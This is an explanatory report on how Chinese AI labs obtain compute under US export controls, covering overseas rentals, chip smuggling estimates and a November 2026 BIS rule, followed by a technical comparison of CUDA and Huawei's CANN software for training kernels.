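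China Money Network reported in October 2026 that Tencent had agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, and that ByteDance and Alibaba were pursuing similar agreements. The data centres have Nvidia's latest chips, such as the B300. Tencent's lease covers more than 30 times as many GPUs as DePue's best estimate for Kimi K3, the largest training run he examined, so most of the capacity is probably for research and serving users, with a small part for pre-training.

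For pre-training, though, the 30% figure understates how much renting matters. The US government has never allowed sales of Blackwell data-centre chips, Nvidia's current generation, to China, so Chinese labs that trained on them used either machines abroad or smuggled chips. Only using machines abroad was lawful, and that meant renting unless the company built its own data centre in the United States.

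After Moonshot released K3, US officials began looking more closely at how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. A US agency was mapping these rentals in August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia tightened its own terms before the government acted, and told cloud partners that at least 51% of their business must be non-Chinese.

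### Smuggling

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is 750,000 to one million chips. The firm noticed that manufacturers ship considerably more GPUs than data centres outside China report installing. Much of its evidence is private, but Nanos and colleagues published a part based on trade statistics.

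China's customs office records where a product was made, while Taiwan's records where it goes next. When a company ships a Taiwanese server to Malaysia and someone then sends it on to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. A gap between their figures therefore points to trade through third countries. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

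That alone doesn't prove anything illegal, because the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But Nanos and colleagues found that the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server and about the price of a machine with eight advanced AI chips. The average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade was worth roughly $11 billion or more for the year.

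At $400,000 per server, $11 billion buys about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server has eight. That is between a fifth and a third of the number implied by 1.5 gigawatts, so most of the larger estimate depends on data that outsiders can't check. Licensed H200s became available in 2026, but they probably explain little of the price rise, because the licence conditions assume that the chips leave from the United States and Beijing had let few of them in. Based on the public figures, it seems likely that at least tens of thousands of chips were smuggled. The total of 1.5 gigawatts is possible but much less certain.

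The best-known allegation about a particular lab came in December 2025, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips from equipment that was dismantled overseas and smuggled into China in pieces. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network. The fingerprints in DeepSeek's V4 models, published almost a year later, support the claim that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips, but the smuggling claim still depends on unnamed sources.

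Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, alleged in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. At that time a Thai company with no Chinese parent could generally import such chips without a licence and rent them out, and Stanciuc treats K3 as exposing this gap in the rules on remote access. Kratsios's statement does not establish that the arrangement was unlawful, as it would have been if, for example, the Thai buyer was a front for a Chinese company.

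Smuggled chips have also become expensive. Downing reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million by early November.

### Linking workstation chips

Nvidia also sells graphics cards for professional desktop computers, and some versions comply with US rules for China. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have been buying two of these, the RTX Pro 6000D and RTX Pro 5000, for simpler AI work. According to China Money Network, Chinese companies have reportedly preordered more than two million of a newer one, the RTX Pro 5500. It also says Chinese regulators are examining whether the companies need them.

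In December 2026, The Information reported that ByteDance and other companies had recently found they could train AI models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia desktop chips. *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* cites three people with direct knowledge.

However, these chips move data slowly. The table compares the standard RTX Pro 6000, which is stronger than the 6000D version for China, with two data-centre chips.

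| | H800 | B200 | RTX Pro 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | about 180 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory speed (per second) | 3.35 TB | about 8 TB | 1.8 TB |
| Connection to other chips in the server (per second) | 400 GB | 1,800 GB | 128 GB |

Memory is not much of a problem, since about 85 of these cards could hold the roughly 8 terabytes that training DeepSeek-V3 requires. But the card has no NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between chips, so all its traffic goes through the server's ordinary expansion slots at less than a third of the H800's speed. DeepSeek's engineers already had to work around delays from the H800's slow connections, and the delays on these cards would be much longer.

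A lab can reduce traffic between chips by training a smaller model, keeping each token's experts on fewer machines, or giving each chip a block of consecutive layers so that data moves only between blocks. Each of these limits the model's design or leaves some chips idle. The Information's report makes it plausible that Chinese companies can train useful models on these cards, but a run the size of Kimi K3 would be much harder. The cards do run CUDA, so the labs can keep most of their existing software.

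### The US rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule that ended the free rental of large amounts of computing power. It took effect on 19 November, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, according to the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the term that an executive order told federal agencies to use for AI.)

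*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the party doing so knows that they are going to a data centre that will give a covered company "a significant volume of computing power". It does not simply declare remote access to be an export. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, even if the company gets access through an intermediary. BIS will consider applications case by case.

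The rule also applies to an operator that imported its chips for local clients and later starts renting a significant volume to a Chinese company. It needs a licence at that point. Operators that already had such customers on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving them. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing their supply of new chips.

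"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, as Morrison Foerster explain. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes:

**H800: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP**

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips**

The H100 and H200 have the same rating as the H800. A B200 is rated at about 36,000, so the limit equals about 330 B200s. DePue's best estimates for the Blackwell runs are all above that, and the smallest is for MiniMax-M3. A lab that rented just under the limit in H800s would need about 14 months to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 35% utilisation.

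A company can't avoid the limit by spreading one job over several connected sites. The rule adds together "linked data centres", meaning facilities that share resources, balance work and replicate data as a single system. Sites that do none of this count separately. Using separate sites helps with inference much more than with training. The groups of H800s that DeepSeek used to serve V3 were well below the limit, but a pre-training run needs all its chips connected.

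The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products in an online shop or videos in an app. This exemption is valuable to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but hard to police, because a company could use the same chips to recommend videos and train a language model.

The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to almost any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Oracle could therefore bring chips into Malaysia for an American customer without a licence, but the exemption does not cover renting 100,000 of them to Tencent.

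It isn't clear that the rule covers a Chinese company's data centre inside the United States. The new control applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips in such a data centre never leave the United States. Morrison Foerster also call the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rental deployments "contestable". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the text.

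### The first effects

Tencent and Alibaba responded within days. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop with reduced access to advanced computing. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres. Kok and colleagues report both statements. They also report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. China's Commerce Ministry had warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

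Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and the server makers Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver machines already on order. Nanos and colleagues relay these reports and say that some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

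Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank Investment Banking Group, expects the rule to hurt start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax most. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu invested early in their own data centres in China, while the start-ups may have to rent computing power from these rivals. Moonshot and MiniMax are two of the four labs whose recent models show signs of Blackwell use.

Tencent and Alibaba have an interest in describing the rule as damaging, and no lab has yet had to do without its rented chips for long. The deadline for existing services is in February, and BIS may grant some licences. But labs can no longer count on adding Blackwell capacity abroad, while both governments have made it difficult to get H200s in China.

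## CUDA and why training code depends on it

Chinese labs have a strong reason to train on domestic chips because Nvidia's are so hard to get, but most of their training code depends on CUDA. CUDA refers to several things, some much harder to replace than others.

In the narrow sense, CUDA is a programming language that extends C++, together with its compiler. Nvidia released it in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for calculations other than graphics. A programmer writes a function, called a kernel, as instructions for a single thread and sets how many threads will run it. The threads are grouped into blocks, and the threads in each block run on the same core and share a small, fast memory. The compiler translates the kernel into PTX, an instruction language common to Nvidia's GPUs, and then into machine code for a particular chip.

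CUDA also includes Nvidia's libraries of ready-made kernels, such as cuBLAS for matrix multiplication. In its broadest sense, the name covers everything programmers have built on the language and libraries, including open-source code, the labs' own training systems and engineers' skill at making Nvidia chips run fast. SCMP's insiders mostly meant this broad sense. According to *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready*, the labs designed their models, training tools and internal workflows around CUDA. A rival can write a similar language and similar libraries in a few years, but it can't bring over the code that others have written for CUDA.

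### The layers of a training run

A large training run uses several layers of software, and the lower ones depend more on the chip.

| Layer | Examples | What it does | Dependence on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | Turns short Python programs into operations on matrices and works out the gradients | Low, since any chip maker can supply its own version of each operation |
| Training system | Megatron | Divides a model and its training text among many chips | Moderate, since Nvidia develops it for its own GPUs |
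| Mathematical libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN | Supply ready-made kernels for common operations | Complete |
| Communication library | NCCL | Moves gradients and other data between chips | Complete |
| Hand-written kernels | FlashMLA, FlashKDA | Carry out operations that the libraries lack or do slowly | High, and often limited to certain generations |
| Instructions | PTX, machine code | Control the hardware directly | Complete |

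LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* describes a run that used most of these layers. Developers trained K3 further with reinforcement learning on 64 GB300s. A Megatron-based system handled the training, while SGLang, a program for running models, generated the trial answers on the same chips. Nvidia supplied or helped write some of SGLang's kernels for K3, and these replaced cuBLAS in places.

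### One attention layer, from PyTorch to the chip

In PyTorch, the core of an attention layer takes one line:

`scaled_dot_product_attention(q, k, v)`

The model has already calculated three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. The line compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values:

**output = softmax(Q × Kᵀ ÷ √d) × V**

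Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of one query. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one.

A simple program would calculate the whole table of scores, store it, apply the softmax and then multiply by the values. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the table has about 16 billion entries, which take up 33 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers. Each of the dozens of attention heads in a layer needs its own table. The program would spend most of its time moving the tables in and out of memory.

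PyTorch instead picks a single kernel that does all the steps together. It checks which chip holds the data and the data's number format, and on an Nvidia GPU it may choose a version of the open-source FlashAttention kernel or a kernel from cuDNN. The processor then starts the kernel on the GPU. The queries, keys and values all start in the GPU's main memory, according to a guide to FlashAttention-4 by the cloud company Modal (2025). Each block of threads loads a small tile of queries, then works through the keys and values one tile at a time. Tensor Cores, the chip's units for matrix multiplication, calculate the scores. Other units calculate the exponentials for the softmax, and the Tensor Cores multiply the weights by the values. The block keeps a running total and writes only the finished output to main memory, so the full table never exists.

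None of this is visible in the line of Python, but the kernel's speed depends on how much fast memory each core has, how large a tile the Tensor Cores accept, and how well the programmer has overlapped copying data with arithmetic.

Such a kernel may not work even on a new Nvidia chip. FlashAttention-3 was the leading attention kernel for Hopper, but PyTorch's developers found that it did not work on Blackwell, because Nvidia had replaced the Tensor Core instructions it used. *FlashAttention-4*, by Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, also had to change the method itself. According to its online summary, 16-bit matrix multiplication rose from 1 to 2.25 quadrillion operations per second between the H100 and the B200, but the number of units that calculate exponentials stayed the same. A schedule that kept every part of an H100 busy would therefore leave the B200's Tensor Cores waiting for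 exponentials.

So even labs that stay with Nvidia need their fastest kernels rewritten for a new generation of chips, but Nvidia and open-source developers do much of that work and publish the results.

### Why ordinary code moves and frontier code does not

A PyTorch program lists operations without specifying how a chip should perform them. If another chip maker has supplied its own version of each operation, a researcher can often move a small model by changing the name of the device and a few settings. The program then gives the right answers, but it may be far too slow.

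*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) measured how much specialized kernels can speed up a model. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, V4-Pro ran on AMD's MI355X but generated only one or two tokens per second for each user. AMD's engineers raised its throughput more than 100-fold in 26 days, almost entirely by replacing PyTorch's general-purpose code with specialized kernels, some of which let the chip use the model's original 4-bit weights instead of 8-bit ones. These tests were of inference, but slow kernels would matter even more in training, where a two-month run would take more than 16 years at a hundredth of its normal speed.

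This affects frontier labs most because they keep changing the design of their models. A library can only include operations its developers know about, and a lab trains with a new kind of attention months before anyone else has heard of it. *DeepSeek-V4* says the model's design would have required hundreds of small PyTorch operations, each reading its data from memory and writing it back. DeepSeek wrote combined kernels to replace most of them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that most layers of the later model need only 15 kernels to process the user's text and 11 to write each token of the answer.

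### DeepSeek's kernels

DeepSeek has published many of its kernels. FlashMLA handles attention, DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, and DeepEP sends tokens to the experts of a mixture-of-experts model and back. DeepSeek's *FlashMLA* page lists support only for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. One of FlashMLA's four kernels works only on Hopper, and another only on Blackwell.

DeepGEMM exists partly because of low-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek's fix for the H800's rounding errors could be unnecessary or insufficient on a chip that adds numbers differently.

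DeepSeek also wanted results that it could reproduce exactly. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. cuBLAS may change the order when the batch size changes, so DeepSeek replaced it with DeepGEMM throughout V4. For attention, DeepSeek wrote two kernels that add in the same order as each other. One processes each text on a single core, and the other splits a text across several cores when there are too few texts to use the whole chip. The second kernel relies on distributed shared memory, a feature of Nvidia's recent chips that lets cores exchange data quickly.

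In the backward pass, DeepSeek gave each core its own space to add up gradients, then combined the totals in a fixed order. Because the results are reproducible, engineers who see a loss spike can repeat the step and look for the cause. Moving to another chip would put much of this reproducibility at risk, because the new kernels would have to match the order of every sum as well as the formula.

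Communication is the hardest part to separate from the hardware. DeepSeek's MegaMoE kernel divides the experts into small groups, or waves. While the chip calculates with one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the last. The traffic causes no delay as long as it takes no longer than the arithmetic. For each token it sends to an expert, V4-Pro does 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes, where h is the number of values that represent a token and d is the width of the expert's inner layer, 3,072. The condition is therefore:

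**chip speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte**

A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second needs a link of about 163 gigabytes per second. If the link is slower, the arithmetic units sit idle, and engineers have to change the schedule or the model. DeepSeek measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times in general inference and up to 1.96 times when answers had to come quickly. Its tests on both Nvidia and Huawei chips show that the method is portable, but the code it published is for CUDA.

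### FlashKDA and MoonEP

Moonshot did similar work for Kimi K3. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which stores a fixed grid of 128 × 128 numbers for each attention head instead of a KV cache that grows with the text. The simplest program updates this grid one token at a time. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that this makes poor use of an Nvidia chip, because Tensor Cores can only multiply one matrix by another and a single token supplies a vector. The chip's general-purpose units do the work instead, and on an H100 they do about 67 trillion operations per second, compared with 990 trillion for the Tensor Cores.

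Moonshot's FlashKDA library processes 16 tokens at a time, which turns the updates into matrix multiplications. It also cuts the number of sequential steps for a million-token text from a million to 62,500. One kernel prepares all the groups of 16 in parallel, and a second goes through them in order. This two-kernel design was at least 15% faster than a prototype that used one kernel.

Moonshot also changed the model's mathematics to suit the hardware. At each token, KDA multiplies the stored numbers by a decay factor between 0 and 1, and the fast method has to divide by the product of these factors. In an earlier model, the factor could come so close to zero that the division overflowed, so some tiles needed a slower calculation without Tensor Cores. K3 keeps the factor above e⁻⁵, so the product over 16 tokens can't fall below e⁻⁸⁰ and its reciprocal stays under about 5.5 × 10³⁴. This is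 below the 16-bit format's maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the division doesn't overflow and every tile can use the Tensor Cores.

Aesop Academy (2026) reports that FlashKDA processes a user's text 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the standard open-source version on Nvidia's H20. *FlashKDA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Hopper or a later generation and CUDA 12.9 as requirements. The matrix instructions are older than Hopper, but the code that moves data relies on Hopper's hardware for copying tiles in the background. Moonshot has published only the forward pass and kept the kernel for the backward pass private, so another chip maker that wanted to support training would have to write that kernel itself.

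MoonEP does the same job as DeepEP but also balances the load. Some experts receive more tokens than others, and without balancing, all the chips have to wait for the busiest one. *MoonEP* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the library makes temporary copies of overloaded experts on less busy chips, so that every chip processes the same number of tokens. Suppose eight chips each hold 4,096 tokens, and each token goes to eight experts. With MoonEP, each chip receives exactly 32,768 token copies. DeepEP has to reserve space for the worst case, in which all 262,144 copies go to one chip.

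In Moonshot's tests on H20s, training with DeepEP slowed as the load became more uneven and eventually ran out of memory, while training with MoonEP stayed at a constant speed. MoonEP copies the experts over NVLink and lets each chip read the others' memory directly. Its page lists only Nvidia GPUs as supported, and support for Alibaba's Zhenwu PPU chip is under review.

### How lock-in works

Economists call the main mechanism an indirect network effect. Developers write tools for the platform with the most users, and those tools attract more users. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia reported that more than 5.9 million developers used CUDA and its other software. Few of them can write kernels for a large training run, but any of them may find bugs, answer questions or contribute code.

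Chinese labs help sustain this dependence on CUDA. DeepSeek published DeepEP, a communication library for mixture-of-experts models, for Nvidia chips, and Nvidia then adapted some of DeepEP's kernels for software built on NCCL. Nvidia's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel* presents another library for the same task. Other chip makers have to port such software to their own chips. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU designer, has published *MT DeepEP*, which needs the company's own MUSA software in place of CUDA and its MTLink connections in place of NVLink. Its engineers must then port each improvement DeepSeek makes to the original.

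Developers can remain locked in to Nvidia chips even when Nvidia's own software is poor, because other programs run on the same chips. When V4-Pro came out, the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang ran it on Nvidia chips almost at once, but Nvidia's own library, TensorRT-LLM, did not. One of its kernels was written for tokens with 4,096 values, whereas V4-Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that rejected other sizes but didn't change the kernel. For more than a week, the default settings corrupted the model's output without causing a crash, until Shan and colleagues supplied a fix. Users of Nvidia chips could switch to another program in the meantime. On a platform with one maintainer and few users, the same mistake might have left them unable to run the model at all.

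The first lab to move a large training run off CUDA has to find the bugs and write the missing tools, and later labs benefit from its work. Each lab therefore has a reason to let a competitor go first, even if all of them would be better off with a second good platform.

### Portable kernel languages

A lab can reduce its dependence on CUDA by writing kernels in a language that works on several kinds of chip. The best known is Triton, which Philippe Tillet created during his doctoral research at Harvard and later developed at OpenAI. The programmer describes operations on tiles of data in Python, and the compiler determines how to divide the work among threads and where to keep the data. TileLang is similar but gives the programmer more control. If each chip has a compiler for the language, the same source code can in principle run on all of them.

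DeepSeek wrote most of V4's combined kernels in TileLang and found their speed competitive with hand-written CUDA. AMD's 100-fold improvement also relied partly on Triton and TileLang. These results are good evidence that a capable team can support a new model on a rival chip within weeks, at least for inference.

But portable code is often not fast. AMD's team first moved V4's attention to TileLang and later replaced that version with one in Triton. PyTorch's developers turned to lower-level code to get good performance from Blackwell. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the V4 models on Huawei chips. The engineers rewrote several Triton kernels in Huawei's own language because the originals split the work into unnecessary stages. Nvidia has also released its own Python language, CuTe DSL, which is easier to use than C++ but produces code only for Nvidia chips. FlashAttention-4 and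 MoonEP both use it.

CUDA also remains the standard for checking that kernels are correct. DeepSeek matched TileLang's rules for simplifying arithmetic to those of Nvidia's compiler, so that a TileLang kernel can produce exactly the same output, bit for bit, as a hand-written CUDA one. This makes kernels easier to check, but engineers still need an Nvidia chip and a CUDA version for comparison.

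### Kernels written by AI

AI models may weaken the lock-in more than any programming language does, because they can rewrite the code themselves. KernelBench, a Stanford paper from February 2025, tested models on 250 tasks and found that the best ones wrote correct code that matched PyTorch's speed less than 20% of the time. By July 2026, according to Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3, an early version of K3 had done most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development. K3 also wrote a small Triton-like compiler that matched or beat Triton's speed on the benchmarks it supports. The compiler produces PTX, so it too is for Nvidia chips.

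*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) used a group of AI agents to write a KDA kernel. On a B300, it ran 3.54 times as fast as FlashKDA, while three versions of a competing kernel ran 2.85 to 3.02 times as fast. FlashKDA uses older matrix instructions and Moonshot published its benchmarks on the H20, so part of the gain probably comes from tuning for a newer chip. The agents could also read FlashKDA, FlashAttention-4 and Nvidia's own example code. The large stock of public CUDA code helps AI programmers as much as human ones, and so far it gives Nvidia an advantage in AI-written kernels too. The agents also worked on a KDA kernel for AMD's MI350X, but each case was a single run.

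Developers have to supply the missing knowledge for less familiar chips. *Beyond Experience* (2026) describes a system that writes kernels for NPUs by giving its agents the chip maker's programming guide, working examples, open-source kernel libraries and facts about the installed software. If this works well, a chip maker could make up for a small community of programmers by publishing good documentation.

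The remaining difficulty is testing. *JustGoal* (2026) reports AI-written kernels that beat expert ones on the B200, but it covers only selected operations and sizes, and warns that passing a limited set of tests doesn't guarantee correct results for every valid input. A pre-training run puts trillions of tokens through the same kernels, so a rare error that no test caught could appear weeks into the run. AI can greatly reduce the labour of writing kernels for a Chinese chip, but a lab would still need long trial runs on that chip before trusting the kernels with its largest model.

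## CANN and how it differs from CUDA

CANN does most of the same jobs for Huawei's Ascend chips that CUDA does for Nvidia's. It runs operations from frameworks such as PyTorch on the chip, so most users never have to deal with the hardware (Xinhua, *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem*, 2025). Huawei divides CANN into layers, nearly all of which have an Nvidia counterpart. The table also lists the frameworks and tools that work with each platform.

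| Job | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, which supports CUDA directly | PyTorch with the torch_npu adapter, or Huawei's own MindSpore |
| Dividing a model among many chips | Megatron | MindSpeed |
| Optimising a whole model at once | CUDA Graphs, TensorRT | GE (Graph Engine) |
| Ready-made kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN's operator libraries |
| Templates for matrix kernels | CUTLASS | CATLASS |
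| Moving data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Writing new kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |
| Compiling kernels | NVCC | BiSheng |
| Debugging and profiling | Nsight | MindStudio |

When a researcher moves a PyTorch program to Ascend, the torch_npu adapter passes each operation to the matching CANN kernel. Slides by Huawei (2026) show another route, where PyTorch's own compiler generates kernels in the Triton language and a version of Triton for Ascend compiles them. MindSpore replaces PyTorch, so a lab would have to rewrite its PyTorch model to use MindSpore.

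CANN and CUDA have matching layers, but an Ascend C kernel and a CUDA kernel for the same operation can have very little in common, because the chips divide up the work differently.

### How an Ascend chip works

An Nvidia core contains Tensor Cores, which multiply matrices, and general-purpose units for everything else. Both use the core's registers and its small, fast memory. Huawei put these jobs on separate cores. Cube cores multiply matrices, while Vector cores do element-by-element work such as additions and exponentials. Each has its own memory and stream of instructions. A Cube core can't send its results directly to a Vector core. As *AscendFHE* (2026) describes, the data has to go through global memory, which all the cores share, and the program must signal the receiving core when the data is ready.

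According to *AMLA* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei engineers, the 910C has two dies, each with 24 Cube cores and 48 Vector cores. Each Vector core uses a 192-kilobyte memory called the Unified Buffer. Each Cube core has a 512-kilobyte L1 memory and, closer to the arithmetic units, three L0 memories, two for inputs and one for results.

The programmer has to move data through these stores explicitly. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) contrasts this with recent Nvidia GPUs, where one piece of hardware fetches tiles of a matrix on its own and another keeps track of when they arrive. On Ascend, even a plain matrix multiplication takes four steps:

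1. One transfer engine copies tiles of both matrices from global memory to L1.
2. Another copies smaller tiles from L1 to the L0 input stores.
3. The Cube core multiplies them and adds the products to a running total in the L0 result store.
4. A further unit copies the finished tile back to global memory.

The chip must run all four steps at once, on different tiles, to be fast. *Ascend-SpMM* (2026) explains that each engine carries out its transfers one at a time, but different engines can work in parallel. The programmer therefore splits each store into several buffers and fills one while the chip reads another. Tiles that are too small leave the Cube core idle for part of the time. If the partial sums outgrow the L0 result store, the core has to keep sending them to global memory, which is much slower.

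In Ascend C, a kernel on a Vector core typically copies data in, computes and copies the result out, passing data between these stages through queues. The queues spare the programmer some manual synchronisation, but *AgenticCANN* (2026) warns that small mistakes in tile size, memory alignment or the queues can stop a kernel from compiling or make it read the wrong memory.

CUDA gives the programmer more help than CANN does. An Nvidia core holds many groups of threads and switches to another when one is waiting for data, so a simple kernel can run reasonably well without a detailed schedule. This advantage is smaller for the fastest kernels, such as FlashAttention and FlashMLA, whose programmers also plan data movement by hand. But they plan it for Nvidia's registers and shared memory, so that planning doesn't carry over to CANN.

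### Attention on both chips

DeepSeek's attention method, multi-head latent attention, shows the difference well. Both DeepSeek and Huawei have written fast kernels for using it in inference. Like FlashAttention, both work in blocks and keep a running output. On Ascend, the standard method takes four stages per block:

1. The Cube cores multiply the queries by a block of keys to get scores.
2. The Vector cores turn the scores into weights with the softmax.
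3. The Cube cores multiply the weights by the values.
4. The Vector cores rescale the running output and add the new result to it.

The rescaling is necessary because the softmax uses exponentials, which quickly become too large for the number format. To prevent this, the kernel subtracts the highest score so far from every score. When a later block contains a higher score, the earlier output is too large by a known factor, so the kernel has to scale it down.

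On Ascend, the data crosses global memory each time the work passes between Cube and Vector cores. The last stage causes the most trouble because its running output is so large. With 128 query heads and 512 four-byte values per head, the output takes up 256 kilobytes. Each Cube core has two Vector cores, so each Vector core would have to hold 128 kilobytes of the output in a 192-kilobyte buffer that must also hold other data. In practice, the Vector cores reload the running output from global memory for every block and write it back.

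DeepSeek's engineers had a related problem on the H800, where each core has 256 kilobytes of registers. An output of 128 rows would fill them all, so their FlashMLA kernel handles 64 rows at a time, which takes 128 kilobytes. It also splits the output by columns and alternates between the parts, so the Tensor Cores can work on one while the general-purpose units rescale another. This schedule requires both kinds of unit to share a core, so a line-by-line translation would not run on an Ascend chip, which puts them in separate cores.

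Liao and colleagues changed the arithmetic instead. Ascend can add a number to a value in global memory without first bringing the value to a core, but rescaling is a multiplication. Their kernel, AMLA, rounds the scaling factor to a power of two, because computers store a 32-bit decimal number partly as an exponent. Multiplying by a power of two only changes that exponent, which an integer addition can do:

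**bits(F × 2ⁿ) = bits(F) + n × 2²³**

Here bits(F) is the stored bit pattern of F, read as an integer. For example, the chip turns 6 into 1.5 by subtracting 2 × 2²³ from the bit pattern for 6. The rounding leaves a factor between about 0.71 and 1.41, which the kernel includes in the softmax stage. The running output can then stay in global memory, and the loop no longer needs the fourth stage.

The kernel needed two more changes. It starts work on later blocks early so that the Cube cores don't have to wait for the softmax, and it corrects a small error caused by rounding the leftover factor to 16 bits. With that correction, AMLA was about as accurate as the standard method in tests on random inputs.

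Liao and colleagues timed AMLA against a GPU with the H800's arithmetic and memory speeds. The table gives some of their results for a batch of 96 texts.

| Tokens in each text | Queries per text | 910C time (µs) | GPU time (µs) | 910C utilisation | GPU utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 95 | 85 | 40.9% | 32.6% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 241 | 215 | 64.1% | 51.5% |
| 16,384 | 1 | 830 | 766 | 74.5% | 57.8% |
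| 16,384 | 2 | 1,427 | 1,314 | 86.8% | 67.4% |

The 910C used more of its theoretical speed than the H800 in all twelve tests but still took 4% to 17% longer. Its peak is about 707 trillion operations per second, well below the H800's 989 trillion. Part of the H800's lower utilisation is due to the chip slowing down under heavy load, and FlashMLA reaches 80% of that reduced peak.

Well-written Ascend code can nearly match an H800 on an important operation, but Huawei's own specialists had to develop new mathematics to achieve this. The kernel also covers only inference. Training needs a backward pass as well, which has its own stages and memory problems.

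### What developers find lacking

*SLAI T-Rex* is the most detailed public account of training a large model with CANN. It comes from a research institute in Shenzhen that post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 910Cs. The engineers recorded more than 200,000 kernel launches in a single training step. Ordinary matrix multiplication ran well, keeping the Cube cores 85% to 95% busy, but operations that were new or specific to the model caused problems.

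The backward pass of V4's sparse attention was the most time-consuming kernel, taking about 17% of the computing time. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, so the kernel has to collect data from scattered places in memory. The chip's vector arithmetic units were active less than 10% of the time while the kernel ran.

Other operations had no combined kernel, so PyTorch broke them into long chains of small kernels. These included part of V4's widened connections between layers and its method for encoding each token's position. In that one step, a kernel that only converts numbers between formats ran 40,063 times. Utilisation was 11.67% on the open-source setup the engineers started from. They raised it to 34.22% by writing better kernels and changing how they divided the model and managed its memory.

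*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026) points out that engineers have to choose tiles and schedules for Ascend again with each new family of models.

A kernel can also run but give slightly wrong results. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) is about AI-written Ascend C kernels that compile but fail a numerical check. Typical causes are adding numbers in a 16-bit format, misaligned memory and mistakes at the edges of tiles. These errors are hard to recognise when a lab moves from Nvidia, because a correct kernel that adds numbers in a different order will also give slightly different results. Engineers must decide how large a difference to accept.

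There is less evidence on debugging tools. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* describes a system that locates faults by adding its own checks to the kernel, which suggests that the standard tools don't do this automatically. But developers can at least measure speed in detail, since the profiling in *SLAI T-Rex* shows how busy each part of the chip was during each kernel.

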